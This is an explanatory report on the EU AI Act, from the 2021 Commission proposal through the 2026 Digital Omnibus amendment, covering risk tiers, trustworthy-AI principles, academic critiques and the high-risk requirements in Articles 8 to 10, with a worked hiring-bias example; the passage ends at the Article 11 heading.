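# Trustworthy AI requirements and the sharing of duties in the EU AI Act, from the 2021 proposal to the amended law

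## The 2021 proposal and the product-safety law behind it

The Artificial Intelligence Act is the European Union's general law on AI. It applies to companies and public bodies that build, sell or use AI systems in the EU, with stricter rules for systems that could cause worse harm. The European Commission, the EU body that drafts legislation, published the first version on 21 April 2021. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, where national governments sit, adopted a changed version in 2024 and amended it in July 2026. Article numbers and terms differ between the 2021 draft ("the proposal"), the law as adopted in 2024 ("the Act") and the law since July 2026 ("the amended Act").

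In one sentence of its *Explanatory Memorandum* to the draft, the European Commission called both for requirements that would make AI trustworthy and for "proportionate obligations" on everyone in the value chain. The value chain, a term that neither the proposal nor the Act defines, means roughly everyone involved in building, supplying or using an AI system. The requirements came largely from ethics guidelines that an expert group had written for the Commission in 2019. The way of dividing duties came from EU law on the safety of products such as toys, lifts and machinery.

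### Why the Commission wanted a law

The European Commission had made its case in February 2020 in its *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence*. A white paper sets out policy options before a law is drafted. According to the Commission, citizens feared being powerless to defend their rights against algorithmic decisions, companies feared legal uncertainty, and lack of trust was a main reason AI was spreading more slowly than it could. It proposed building what it called an "ecosystem of trust".

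Much of the harm the 2021 proposal was meant to prevent was already illegal. EU rules on discrimination, data protection and product safety apply whether or not a computer made the decision. But these rules were hard to enforce because many AI systems are opaque. A person whom a system has turned down may be unable to find out how it reached the result, and so may an inspector. Without that evidence, it is hard to show that anyone broke the law. The proposal's many duties to document, log and explain are largely there to make the older laws enforceable.

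Another worry was the single market. Germany's Data Ethics Commission had called for a five-level system of regulation, Denmark had launched a prototype "Data Ethics Seal", and Malta had introduced voluntary certification. If each country made its own rules, a company selling AI across the EU would face up to 27 sets of them.

That worry also gave the EU legal grounds to act. The EU can legislate only where its treaties allow, and the Commission relied mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets the EU harmonise national rules to keep the internal market working. For the restrictions on police use of facial recognition and similar techniques, it added Article 16, on personal data. The choice of legal basis partly explains the form of the law. The proposal aims to protect the fundamental rights in the EU's Charter, such as privacy and non-discrimination,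 but it does so by setting conditions for putting a product on the market. A company that meets the conditions may sell throughout the EU, and national governments may not add their own restrictions unless the regulation expressly allows them.

The Commission considered several designs, from a voluntary label to mandatory requirements for every AI system. It settled on binding rules for high-risk systems only, with voluntary codes of conduct for the rest. Most respondents to its public consultation, which drew 1,215 contributions, had explicitly favoured a risk-based approach.

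### The risk tiers

The European Commission counted three tiers of risk in its memorandum and four on the web page for the draft, its *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021). The only difference is that the web page splits the bottom tier in two.

At the top are practices that pose an unacceptable risk, which the Commission proposed to ban. There were four:

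- manipulating people through subliminal techniques in ways likely to harm them
- exploiting the vulnerabilities of children or people with disabilities in ways likely to harm them
- social scoring by public authorities that leads to unjustified treatment
- police use of real-time biometric identification in public places, with three exceptions.

The list has since grown, and the European Commission's *AI Act* page gives nine for the amended Act.

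High-risk systems, the next tier, are legal only if they meet the requirements and pass a check before sale or use. For limited-risk systems, the tier below, the main duty is to tell people when they are talking to a machine, when a system is reading their emotions, or when a video is synthetic. All other systems carry minimal risk and no new duties.

The disclosure rules apply whether or not a system is high-risk, so the usual picture of this scheme as a pyramid is slightly misleading. A chatbot that interviews job applicants, for example, could fall under both the disclosure rules and the high-risk rules.

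### Two routes to "high-risk"

Nearly all of the proposal's weight rests on the high-risk tier, and a system could enter it in two ways.

The product route covered AI in goods that EU safety law already regulated, such as machinery, lifts and medical devices. An AI system fell under this route only if it was such a product or a safety component of one, and if an outside body had to check that product before sale. Software that helps guide a surgical robot is a typical example. The proposal did not apply directly to cars and aircraft, which have their own, older approval regimes. The Commission would only have to take the AI requirements into account when it next wrote detailed rules under those regimes.

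The list route covers AI that does not belong to a regulated product but can seriously harm someone's rights or prospects. Annex III of the proposal listed these uses of AI under eight headings: biometric identification, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services (credit scoring, for instance), law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice. The Commission could add uses under these headings if they were at least as risky as those already listed, but it could not use this power to add a heading.

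The Act keeps both routes, but one change in numbering causes confusion. The product laws for the product route are listed in Annex II of the proposal but in Annex I of the Act, while Annex III kept its number.

### Why intended purpose decides

Suppose a Canadian firm builds software to rank job applicants. An Irish company imports it into the EU, a reseller distributes it, and a French hospital uses it to hire nurses.

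This software is high-risk by the list route because recruitment is one of the uses under the employment heading. The Commission said it listed such systems because they can shape people's careers and livelihoods, and can perpetuate old patterns of discrimination against women, certain age groups, people with disabilities or ethnic minorities. The software is not a medical device, and it would be just as high-risk if the buyer were a supermarket chain instead of a hospital.

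If the firm sells nearly the same code to rank suppliers of bed linen by price and delivery time, the system is no longer high-risk, even though the mathematics may hardly change. The classification depends on the system's intended purpose, which is the use that the provider (the company that puts the system on the market under its own name) has in mind, including the context and conditions of use.

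Product-safety law works in the same way because a provider has to know before the sale which rules apply, and it cannot know everything that customers will later do. This gives the provider a say in its own classification, so it could describe a hiring tool as a "document organiser" to try to avoid stricter rules. The proposal partly addresses this problem by defining intended purpose to cover the uses described in the provider's sales materials and promotional statements, as well as in the manual and technical documentation. A firm that advertises to hospital recruiters will struggle to argue that it never meant the product for recruitment. The test works less well for software that has no particular purpose, and Parliament and the Council later added separate rules for general-purpose AI models.

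The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the regulation that amended the Act, made the product route depend even more on the purpose the provider intends. An AI system now has a "safety function" if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or to property. Software that only adds convenience or improves performance has no safety function, even inside a regulated machine.

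### The New Legislative Framework

The Commission modelled its proposal on the New Legislative Framework, a common pattern dating from 2008 for EU product laws, such as the one on toy safety.

The law on toys sets essential requirements in fairly general terms: a toy must not endanger the child who plays with it. It leaves most of the engineering to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A manufacturer may use its own solution instead, but then it has to prove that the solution is good enough. If it follows the standard, the authorities presume that the toy meets the requirements the standard covers, which is the system's main attraction for business.

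Before the toy goes on sale, it has to go through a conformity assessment, which checks it against the requirements. The manufacturer does this alone for many products, but the law requires some to be assessed by a notified body, an independent organisation approved by a national authority. The manufacturer then signs a declaration and puts the CE marking on the toy, which can now circulate freely in the EU. After that, national market surveillance authorities inspect goods on sale and can have dangerous ones withdrawn from shops or recalled from customers.

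The framework also gives duties to each business in the supply chain, and gives most of them to the manufacturer. An importer, which brings in goods from outside the EU, must make sure that the manufacturer has met its obligations, and a distributor has a similar but lighter duty of care.

The Commission carried nearly all of this over to AI. The provider takes the manufacturer's place, importers and distributors keep their names, and high-risk systems bear the CE marking. For AI inside a regulated product, the new check becomes part of the check the product already undergoes. If the AI is not sold separately, the manufacturer of the finished product takes on the provider's obligations.

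Systems on the Annex III list had no existing check to which the AI requirements could be added, and the Commission chose self-assessment for them. Only remote biometric identification systems would need assessment by a notified body. The Commission argued that the sector was young, that expertise in auditing AI was only starting to develop, and that professional certifiers knew far more about product safety than about this kind of risk. That is a fair point, but it means the Canadian firm would assess its own ranking software, and no outsider would have to examine it before the hospital began rejecting people with its help. Much would then depend on the authorities that step in afterwards.

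The product-safety law that the Commission started from mainly covers the businesses that make and sell goods. The Commission also gave duties to the organisation that uses the AI system (the "user" in the proposal, the "deployer" in the Act), because it reasoned that someone has to watch how the system performs in real life.

The product-safety model may not fit AI well. A laboratory can measure the lead in a toy's paint, but whether a ranking of job applicants treats older nurses fairly depends on who applies and which measure of fairness is used. People writing standards for fairness also have much less settled practice to draw on.

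### Requirements and obligations

The proposal also takes from product law a distinction it uses throughout, between requirements, which are properties a system must have, and obligations, which are things a person or organisation must do. Article 1 lists requirements for high-risk systems separately from obligations for their operators, a term that covers the provider, the user and the businesses in between. Chapter 2 of Title III sets out the requirements, and Chapter 3 sets out the obligations.

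The human oversight requirement, for example, is that people can effectively oversee the system while it is in use, so the ranking software must let a recruiter understand and question its output. Because software cannot hold legal duties, these fall on the provider and the hospital. The provider must ensure that the software meets the requirement before it goes on sale, and the hospital must use it according to the instructions.

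The conformity assessment tests only whether the system meets the requirements, so a CE marking on the software does not show that the hospital uses it properly. If another company later alters the software, the provider's obligations may pass to that company, but the requirements stay the same.

The proposal does not separate requirements from obligations perfectly. It lists risk management among the requirements, although risk management is a process that someone has to carry out, and Article 9 does not specify who. The recitals, the numbered explanations that precede the articles, identify the provider as responsible. So does the chapter on obligations, where Article 17 makes risk management part of the quality management system that every provider of a high-risk system must have.

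### From proposal to amended Act

The main dates are these:

- 19 February 2020: the Commission publishes the White Paper.
- 21 April 2021: the Commission publishes the proposal.
- 13 June 2024: date of the Act, which appears in the EU's Official Journal on 12 July and enters into force on 1 August.
- 8 July 2026: date of the Digital Omnibus on AI, which appears in the Official Journal on 24 July and enters into force on 27 July.
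- 2 December 2027: the rules for high-risk systems on the Annex III list begin to apply.
- 2 August 2028: the rules for high-risk AI in regulated products begin to apply.

The last two dates are postponements. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union attributed the heavier than expected burden on companies partly to late standards and to delays in setting up national authorities and assessment bodies. The Commission had asked for the standards in May 2023, but the standards bodies missed the original deadline of April 2025 and an extended one of August 2025. By October 2026, they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and were still working on the others, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), an online timeline that its publisher keeps up to date.

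The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) confirms that the delay covers hiring software. The high-risk rules would have applied to the Canadian firm and the French hospital from 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date, but will now apply to them from 2 December 2027.

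## What "trustworthy AI" meant, and what the law kept of it

The phrase "trustworthy AI" comes from the High-Level Expert Group on AI, a body of 52 people that the Commission convened in 2018 to write voluntary ethics guidelines. *The European Union's AI Act*, by Nathalie Smuha and Karen Yeung, says the Commission was still resisting calls for new laws at the time. Industry was warning that regulation would hold Europe back, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, had only just taken effect. Smuha coordinated the expert group until July 2019 and Yeung was a member, so both contributed to the ideas behind a law they have sharply criticized.

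### The 2019 guidelines

In guidelines published on 8 April 2019, the group defined trustworthy AI as AI that is lawful, ethical and robust. Lawful AI complies with all the laws that apply to it. Ethical AI respects ethical principles and values. Robust AI works reliably, both technically and in the social setting where people use it. The group required robustness because even a well-meant system can do harm. It gave advice on ethics and robustness, but not on lawfulness.

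The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), the web page for the document, summarises seven key requirements:

- Human agency and oversight: AI should help people make informed decisions, and people must be able to supervise it. That can mean stepping in on individual decisions, monitoring the system as it runs, or deciding whether to use it at all.
- Technical robustness and safety: a system should be accurate, reliable, reproducible and secure, with a fallback plan in case something goes wrong.
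- Privacy and data governance: besides protecting personal data, an organisation should look after the quality and integrity of its data and control access to it.
- Transparency: an organisation should be able to trace how its system reached a result and explain it in terms that suit the listener. People should know when they are dealing with AI and what its limits are.
- Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: developers should avoid unfair bias, make systems accessible to people with disabilities, and involve the people concerned throughout a system's life.
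- Societal and environmental well-being: AI should benefit everyone, future generations included, and developers should consider its effects on society, the environment and other living beings.
- Accountability: someone must answer for a system and its results. Auditors should be able to assess its algorithms, data and design, and people should have accessible redress.

Some of these concern the AI system itself, and others concern the institutions around it. An engineer can make hiring software more accurate but cannot build in redress for a rejected nurse, which requires an organisation with the power and the duty to hear the nurse's complaint.

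A December 2018 draft of the guidelines drew more than 500 comments, and the Commission endorsed the final version on the day it appeared. The guidelines came with a list of questions for checking a system against each requirement. From 26 June to 1 December 2019, more than 350 organisations tried out this assessment list and commented on it through a survey, in-depth interviews and an online forum. The group published the final list, the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), in July 2020 as a self-assessment checklist for developers and deployers. The Commission later cited the pilot in support of its legal requirements. Feedback of this kind can show whether a company is able to work through a checklist, but it is weak evidence that doing so makes the company's system fairer or safer.

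The group's membership was also controversial. Smuha and Yeung put the industry share at about half, with the rest from academia and civil society. *Algorithmic accountability*, a commentary by the digital rights organisation Access Now, counted a majority of business representatives and only a handful from civil society, and argued that this gave industry's concerns too much weight.

### From guidelines to articles

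In June 2019 the same group published policy recommendations, which attracted much less attention than the guidelines but went further. The group called for new legal safeguards based on risk and wanted the guidelines to be mandatory in the public sector. It also asked the Commission to consider requiring private companies to assess their systems, consult the people concerned and ensure effective redress. A few weeks later Ursula von der Leyen, who was about to become Commission president, promised legislation on AI. Smuha and Yeung say that nobody will ever know whether the recommendations prompted the promise.

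The White Paper of February 2020 drew on the seven requirements to propose duties for high-risk AI only. These duties covered training data, data and record-keeping, information to be provided, robustness and accuracy, and human oversight, with special rules for remote biometric identification. The 2021 proposal set out its requirements in seven articles, Articles 9 to 15. The matching number is a coincidence, and the table below can pair the articles with the original seven requirements only roughly.

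| 2019 guidelines | White Paper, 2020 | Proposal, 2021 | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Human oversight | Article 14 | Oversight became binding |
| Technical robustness and safety | Robustness and accuracy | Articles 9 and 15 | Became binding |
| Privacy and data governance | Training data | Article 10 | Data governance became binding; privacy stayed with the GDPR |
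| Transparency | Information to be provided; records | Articles 11, 12 and 13 | Became binding, but mainly for the benefit of the user organisation |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Training data | Article 10, and Article 15 in part | Narrowed to data quality and bias; much of the rest became voluntary |
| Societal and environmental well-being | None | None | Environmental sustainability became voluntary under Article 69 |
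| Accountability | Records | Articles 11 and 12 | Became documentation and logs |

Human oversight and technical robustness changed least between the guidelines and the proposal. Transparency remained a requirement, but its intended audience changed. The guidelines called for explanations suited to whoever was concerned, including people affected by a decision. Article 13 of the proposal required the provider to inform the user. In the hiring example, the Canadian firm would have to explain its software to the French hospital, but Article 13 did not entitle the applicants to any information. They might learn from the separate disclosure rules that they were talking to a chatbot.

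More of the fairness requirement was lost. Article 10 required providers to use suitable data and to examine it for possible bias, which matters a great deal when software learns from past hiring decisions. But unfairness can also come from the choice of what to predict. *How the EU Can Achieve Legally Trustworthy AI* (Smuha, Ahmed-Rengers and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a public authority that treats arrests as a measure of crime, although the police arrest some innocent people and many crimes lead to no arrest. Article 10 would have required the provider to spell out that assumption, but not to drop it or tell the public about it.

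The other parts of fairness went into Article 69, under which the Commission and national governments were to encourage voluntary codes of conduct. These codes could cover accessibility for people with disabilities, stakeholder participation in design, and the diversity of development teams. They could also cover environmental sustainability, the only part of the requirement on societal and environmental well-being that remained.

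The proposal turned accountability into requirements for technical documentation and automatic logs, which allow an inspector to reconstruct what a provider built and what the system did. The guidelines had also included redress under accountability, but no article of the proposal provided it.

The law mostly kept requirements that a provider can build into a product and show to an inspector before sale, as one would expect from a law modelled on product safety. The European Commission gave a different explanation in its memorandum, which may also be true. It said that it had limited itself to the minimum necessary requirements and that many diligent companies already met them.

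The Act restored a little of what had been lost. Article 16 makes accessibility a binding duty for providers of high-risk systems, and Article 40 requires the Commission to ask the standards bodies for ways of documenting and reducing energy use. Environmental sustainability is otherwise still left to voluntary codes, now under Article 95. Recital 27 lists the seven requirements as non-binding principles.

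### Is an acceptable risk the same as a trustworthy system?

Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, accuse the Commission of confusing two ideas. Their argument, which they limit to AI in public institutions, runs roughly as follows:

1. The Commission wants people to trust AI so that they will use it more.
2. Nobody can trust on command. A legislator can only make AI more trustworthy, let people know, and hope that trust follows.
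3. The proposal equates trustworthiness with acceptable risk. It bans practices whose risk is "unacceptable", and Article 9(4) requires that the risks remaining in a high-risk system be "judged acceptable".
4. Whether a risk is acceptable is a value judgement, and the proposal leaves it mainly to the companies that develop the systems, with outside technical assessors in some cases.
5. These experts' verdict may differ from how far the public trusts a system, and from how far it should.
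6. Trustworthiness takes continuing controls, communication and accountability. It is not something a system simply has or lacks on the day it goes on sale.

They conclude that it is futile to label a complex AI system "trustworthy" before sale, and that a law based on that label may lead people to trust the wrong systems or distrust good ones.

The text of the proposal firmly supports the claim about acceptable risk, but the Commission did not invent the idea. Laux and colleagues themselves note that the expert group's guidelines relied on it heavily, for instance in their call for developers to prevent "unacceptable harm", although the White Paper did not use it.

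Limited evidence suggests that trust and acceptability diverge. Laux and colleagues found 541 papers in two research databases and kept nine empirical studies that measured the relevant kind of trust. In one, US residents trusted human judges more than algorithmic ones and were less willing to take a case to a court that used an algorithm, although they accepted that it might be quicker and cheaper. In another, Japanese respondents trusted a government chatbot less on parenting than on sorting waste. The proposal treated neither chatbot use as high-risk, so it would not have distinguished between them as the respondents did.

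A third study, also from Japan, found that people were more likely to trust an AI-assisted nursing care plan when told that a human remained involved in the decision. Laux and colleagues infer from this that an organisation could win trust by adding a human who has almost no influence on the result. None of the studies had participants from the EU, so they cannot show how Europeans would respond to a law on trustworthy AI or to a CE marking.

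The last premise is partly unfair to the proposal, because Article 9 required providers to manage risks throughout a system's life, and they also had to monitor their systems after sale and report serious incidents. The complaint still holds in a narrower form, since a CE marking is either present or absent and someone who sees it cannot tell how well the later controls work.

*How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment* offers a more sympathetic reading, in which risk is a basis for creating proxies of trustworthiness. Hardly anyone can inspect an AI system, so people need signs they can rely on instead, and regulators oversee whether those signs are accurate. This defence is sensible, but it depends on the quality of the checking, and providers do the checking themselves for most systems listed in Annex III.

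Laux and colleagues would accept a good part of this. They too want intermediaries who can judge on the public's behalf, but they worry about whether those intermediaries would be impartial. Providers choose which notified body to hire and pay its fees, so the body has a reason to please a provider that might hire it again. The dispute is therefore more about who the assessors are and who pays them than about what trust means.

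Article 9's demand that providers eliminate or reduce risks was also in tension with the proposal's aim of a proportionate burden on business, as Fraser and Bello y Villarino argue in *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*. A company can almost always reduce a risk a little further at some cost. The word "acceptable" allows it to stop at some point but doesn't define that point.

Article 1 of the Act lists promoting "human-centric and trustworthy" AI among the law's purposes, but the Act's definitions do not include "trustworthy", so the argument over the word remained unsettled. *Beyond Trustworthy AI*, a critique written after the Act's adoption, objects that the law sets no explicit policy goal for human trust.

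### Responsibility, enforcement and participation

Smuha and colleagues began with lawful AI, the part of the definition that the expert group had left open. They argued that it must mean more than obeying existing laws, since those laws may be inadequate. For AI to be "legally trustworthy", the law must assign responsibility for harms and wrongs appropriately, enforce the resulting duties, and let the public take part in making and overseeing the rules. They tied these demands to fundamental rights, the rule of law and democracy. They also praised much of the proposal, including its bans, logging rules and public database of high-risk systems.

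Their complaint about responsibility, like that of Laux and colleagues, centres on Article 9(4), but they argue from human rights law. It allows interference with most rights, but only for a limited set of purposes and only where the interference is necessary and proportionate. Whoever interferes must justify it, and a court or similar independent body decides whether the justification is sufficient. Under the proposal, the Canadian firm would decide for itself how much risk of unfair rejection was acceptable in its ranking software. It would have to tell the hospital about the remaining risk, but would not have to consult any nurses. Under the GDPR, by contrast, organisations assessing high-risk processing must, where appropriate, seek the views of the people whose data they process.

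A harder case in the same paper involves software that predicts which teenagers are likely to reoffend, so that they can receive therapy. Suppose the provider intended only this use, but the results also begin to affect the teenagers' access to benefits or to school. Smuha and colleagues ask whether the new use counts as misuse, who decides, and whether an average software company knows enough about children's rights to weigh the consequences. The proposal did not clearly answer these questions.

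Smuha and colleagues found that the proposal gave people affected by AI systems no right to complain to an authority, go to court or obtain a remedy if they suspected a breach. They also doubted that national authorities, which could impose fines or order a system off the market, would have enough money and expertise, given the experience with the GDPR. The European Commission's own estimate that enforcement would need between 1 and 25 full-time staff per country does little to dispel that doubt.

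In 2019 the expert group had recommended that the community at large decide which risks are unacceptable. Under the law, the Commission had to consult experts, but not the public, before adding to the list of high-risk uses. Much of the law's practical content would come from standards bodies, where consumer and civil society groups tend to be under-represented because they lack money and technical knowledge.

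Smuha and colleagues conceded that the proposal's legal basis might not allow every change they wanted. This limit matters because a law for the internal market is poorly suited to rebuilding the protection of human rights. In *The EU AI Act*, Almada and Petit see the same difficulty in the adopted law. They call it a medley of product safety and fundamental rights, and warn that it may deliver too little of either.

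### The Commission's answer and the Act's concessions

The memorandum predates both critiques, but it contains the Commission's side of the argument. The Commission wrote that if AI still violated someone's rights, transparency, traceability and strong controls after sale would make effective redress possible. Separate initiatives would deal with liability. In the Commission's public consultation, more than half of those who gave a view on enforcement favoured self-assessment before sale combined with official enforcement afterwards. Support was especially strong among business associations.

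This argument has some merit, because good logs would help an unfairly rejected nurse prove a case under existing discrimination law. But the proposal gave the nurse no right to see those logs, or even to know that they existed. They would have gone to the provider, the user and the authorities.

The Act partly repaired this. Under Article 26, the hospital must tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to make or assist decisions about them. If such a decision seriously affects the nurse, Article 86 gives a right to a clear explanation of the system's role in it. Article 85 lets anyone who suspects a breach complain to a market surveillance authority. Some deployers must also assess the impact on fundamental rights before using a high-risk system.

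Smuha and colleagues also got part of what they wanted on prohibited and high-risk uses. The Act extends the ban on social scoring to private companies. It bans emotion recognition at work and in education, except for medical and safety reasons, and treats most other uses of it as high-risk.

Other objections still stand. Under the Act, it is still the provider who must judge the remaining risks acceptable, and most systems listed in Annex III still need no outside assessment before sale. Providers of some listed systems can also decide that their product is not high-risk, which Smuha and Yeung regard as further diluting weak protection. Article 40 calls for balanced representation in standard-setting, and civil society has seats on an advisory forum, but nobody has to consult the people at risk about how much risk is acceptable. An authority must take the nurse's complaint into account,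 but the Act does not entitle the nurse to compensation.

Separate liability rules were supposed to fill that gap. In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. A revised Product Liability Directive covers software sold from 9 December 2026. It compensates people for injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for an unfair rejection by an employer.

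Opinion on the result remains split, even among people who were close to the process. Bryson, who advised on the Act from its earliest stages, defends the legitimacy of the process in *From Definition to Regulation* (2025) and calls the outcome "rock-solid". Smuha and Yeung see good reasons for scepticism, because the Act delegates critical tasks to providers without adequate oversight or effective redress. Neither view can be tested in practice yet, since the high-risk rules do not apply.

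Providers also have little help in deciding how much risk to leave in their systems, which is the judgement at the centre of the dispute. *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* calls for further official guidance and stresses the role of harmonised standards, but no harmonised standard yet covers risk management.

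## The requirements for high-risk systems, one by one

Without that guidance, a provider has to work mainly from the articles. In the European Commission's proposal, Articles 8 to 15 fill about six pages and cover products as different as hiring software, exam grading and surgical robots. They therefore describe the required results in general terms and leave each provider to work out what these mean for its own product.

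### Article 8: compliance with the requirements

Article 8 of the proposal obliged every high-risk system to meet all the requirements that follow, taking into account its intended purpose and the provider's risk management. The Canadian firm's software therefore has to be good at ranking nurses for French hospitals, regardless of how well it would rank engineers. The Act also applies the "generally acknowledged state of the art" to all the requirements, whereas the proposal had used that phrase only for risk management. Because the state of the art changes, a bias test that satisfies an inspector in 2027 may look out of date in 2030.

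The Act already gave makers of regulated products some relief. The maker of a surgical robot, for example, could include its AI testing and paperwork in the file required under medical-device law. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows that this relief has expanded. Since July 2026, the Commission can also limit individual requirements for such products where the product law protects people at least equally well, and it has until 2 August 2027 to specify these cases. Machinery leaves the scheme almost entirely, because the Commission must write matching AI rules into the separate machinery regulation. None of this helps the Canadian firm, since no product-safety law covers hiring software.

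Some systems will be exempt from the requirements for a while. According to a recital in the Digital Omnibus on AI, a provider that has lawfully sold one unit of a model before the start date may keep selling that model without new certification, as long as its design stays the same. If the Canadian firm sells its software to one private clinic in November 2027, it could sell the same version to a hundred more in 2028. A significant change to the design ends the exemption, so a company that updates its software every few weeks is unlikely to keep it for long.

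### Article 9: risk management

Article 9 of the proposal describes a risk management process that runs throughout a system's life. The provider identifies the known and foreseeable risks and estimates how serious they are, both when customers use the system as intended and when they misuse it in reasonably foreseeable ways. Once the system is on sale, the provider also evaluates risks that show up in data from actual use. It then takes measures against the risks it has found.

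Those measures follow the order of preference used in machine design, where an engineer removes a blade if possible, fits a guard if not, and prints a warning last. Suppose the Canadian firm discovers that its software marks down nurses with a gap in their careers, which disadvantages women returning from maternity leave. Its first duty is to redesign the software so that gaps do not count. If the software cannot read some foreign diplomas reliably, the firm might add a control that sends those applications to a recruiter. It might also warn the hospital not to use the tool for ranking porters, but a warning is the weakest measure because the hospital can ignore it.

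The provider must test the system before sale, using metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that it has set in advance. This stops the provider from running ten tests and picking the one with the best result, but it still chooses the metrics and thresholds itself. An inspector would expect a list of risks, the measures taken against each one, the dated test plan, and the results.

The most important change in the Act is that Article 9(3) now covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce or eliminate through design, development or adequate technical information. This limit makes sense because some risks are outside the provider's control. If a hospital's managers would prefer young nurses whatever the ranking showed, for example, the provider cannot program that preference away. Read literally, though, the limit also excludes any serious risk that nobody knows how to reduce, and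 such a risk may be the best reason not to sell a system at all.

The Act weakened the duty to reduce risks from "as far as possible" to as far as "technically feasible", and dropped the sentence requiring providers to communicate residual risks to the user. Article 13 partly makes up for this omission, because the instructions must still describe foreseeable circumstances that may create risks. However, the Act widened the duty to consider children to include vulnerable groups in general.

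### Article 10: data and data governance

Software that learns from examples needs three kinds of data. The developer uses training data to fit the model and validation data to tune it, and keeps testing data aside for an independent check at the end. Article 10 of the proposal required all three to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete".

The 2021 proposal required data to be free of errors and complete. No real collection of job applications could meet that test, because applicants mistype dates and leave out jobs, and recruiters tick the wrong box. Under the Act, data must be "sufficiently representative", but they need to be free of errors and complete only "to the best extent possible", given what the system is for. Providers can meet this requirement, but an inspector will find it harder to show that a provider has breached it.

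The data must also suit the place where customers will use the system. If the Canadian firm trained its software on applications from Ontario, it would need evidence that the software can handle French nursing diplomas and career paths. It would have to document where its data came from, how it cleaned and labelled them, what is missing, and what it assumes they measure. That assumption matters most here, because past hiring decisions measure whom recruiters liked, which may be a poor guide to who nursed well.

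The proposal required an "examination in view of possible biases", without saying what kind. The Act narrows the examination to biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. But it is also stricter, because it requires appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate these biases, whereas the proposal had mainly required the provider to look for biases.

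### A worked example: two groups of nurses

Suppose the firm tests its software on 800 past applications from nurses (the numbers are invented). Experienced recruiters have already judged each nurse qualified or unqualified, and the firm compares their judgments with the software's shortlist.

| | Under 50 | 50 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 600 | 200 |
| Qualified, according to the recruiters | 300 | 60 |
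| On the software's shortlist | 300 | 44 |
| Qualified and shortlisted | 270 | 42 |
| Qualified but rejected | 30 | 18 |
| Unqualified but shortlisted | 30 | 2 |
| Selection rate (shortlisted ÷ applicants) | 50% | 22% |
| Accuracy (correct decisions ÷ applicants) | 90% | 90% |
| Miss rate (qualified but rejected ÷ qualified) | 10% | 30% |

A decision is correct if the software shortlists a qualified nurse or rejects an unqualified one. The software makes 270 + 270 = 540 correct decisions out of 600 for the younger group, and 42 + 138 = 180 out of 200 for the older group. Accuracy is 90% for both, so a firm that checked only accuracy would find no difference between the groups. But the software is three times as likely to reject a qualified nurse aged 50 or over as a younger one.

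Chance is unlikely to explain the gap. The test included only 60 qualified older nurses, so the 95% confidence interval for their miss rate is wide, from about 20% to 43%, but even its lower end is well above 10%.

The firm could lower the pass mark for older applicants until it shortlists 54 of the 60 qualified ones, which cuts their miss rate to 10%. If this also lets in 18 unqualified nurses, the shortlist contains 72 of the 200 older applicants, or 36%, still well below the 50% for younger ones. To equalise the selection rates too, the firm would have to shortlist 100 older nurses, 46 of them unqualified. It would then pass a third of unqualified older applicants but only a tenth of unqualified younger ones. The conflict arises because the recruiters judged different shares of the two groups to be qualified. Even software that made no mistakes would shortlist 50% of the younger nurses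 and 30% of the older ones, so the firm cannot equalise both the selection rates and the error rates unless its software is no better than chance. A separate pass mark for each age group might also be unlawful age discrimination unless the employer could justify it.

Prejudice in the recruiters' verdicts may explain some of the difference between the two groups. If it does, software that matched those verdicts perfectly would reproduce that prejudice.

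The law requires the firm to look for such a gap, and the Act also requires it to address the gap if it is likely to harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. The law does not specify whether to compare selection rates, miss rates or something else, or how large a gap is too large. Under US federal guidelines for employers from 1978, a group's selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. The software's ratio is 22 ÷ 50, or 44%, so it would clearly fail this rule of thumb. Neither the proposal nor the Act contains a comparable figure. Under existing EU discrimination law, a court would consider whether the software puts older applicants at a particular disadvantage and whether the employer can objectively justify using it. But the firm has to decide whether the gap is acceptable before it sells the software,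 when no court has yet ruled on it.

### Article 4a: sensitive data for detecting bias

The firm can run this test if it knows the applicants' ages. To test for ethnic bias, it would need their ethnicity, which is among the "special categories" of personal data that the GDPR generally forbids organisations to process. The special categories also include health, religion and sexual orientation, but not age or sex.

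Article 10(5) of the proposal made an exception that let providers of high-risk systems process special categories of personal data where strictly necessary to monitor, detect and correct bias. The Act kept the exception and attached detailed conditions. In July 2026 the legislators deleted Article 10(5) and put a broader version of the exception into a new Article 4a.

To use these data, the provider must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough to correct the bias. It must pseudonymise the data or protect them in a similar way, limit their reuse, control and document who has access, and pass them to nobody else. It must delete them once it has corrected the bias or their retention period has ended, whichever comes first. It must also record why it needed them.

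Article 4a also extends the exception to deployers of high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union give the example of tools that assess applications for public permits, where bias can keep certain groups from using public services. The French hospital is therefore allowed, but not required, to check for itself whether the software disadvantages nurses from ethnic minorities, provided that the hospital meets all the conditions.

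The ban on passing data on could cause difficulties, because the hospital knows which applicants it turned away but only the Canadian firm can change the model. The text appears to allow the hospital to tell the firm what it found without handing over the sensitive data behind the finding. Both would also have to obtain those data first, which would be hard because few applicants state their ethnicity on a CV.

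The legislators wanted providers to be able to start this work before the high-risk rules apply. They therefore put the permission in Article 4a, which already applies, rather than in Article 10, which does not apply until December 2027.

### Article 11: technical documentation

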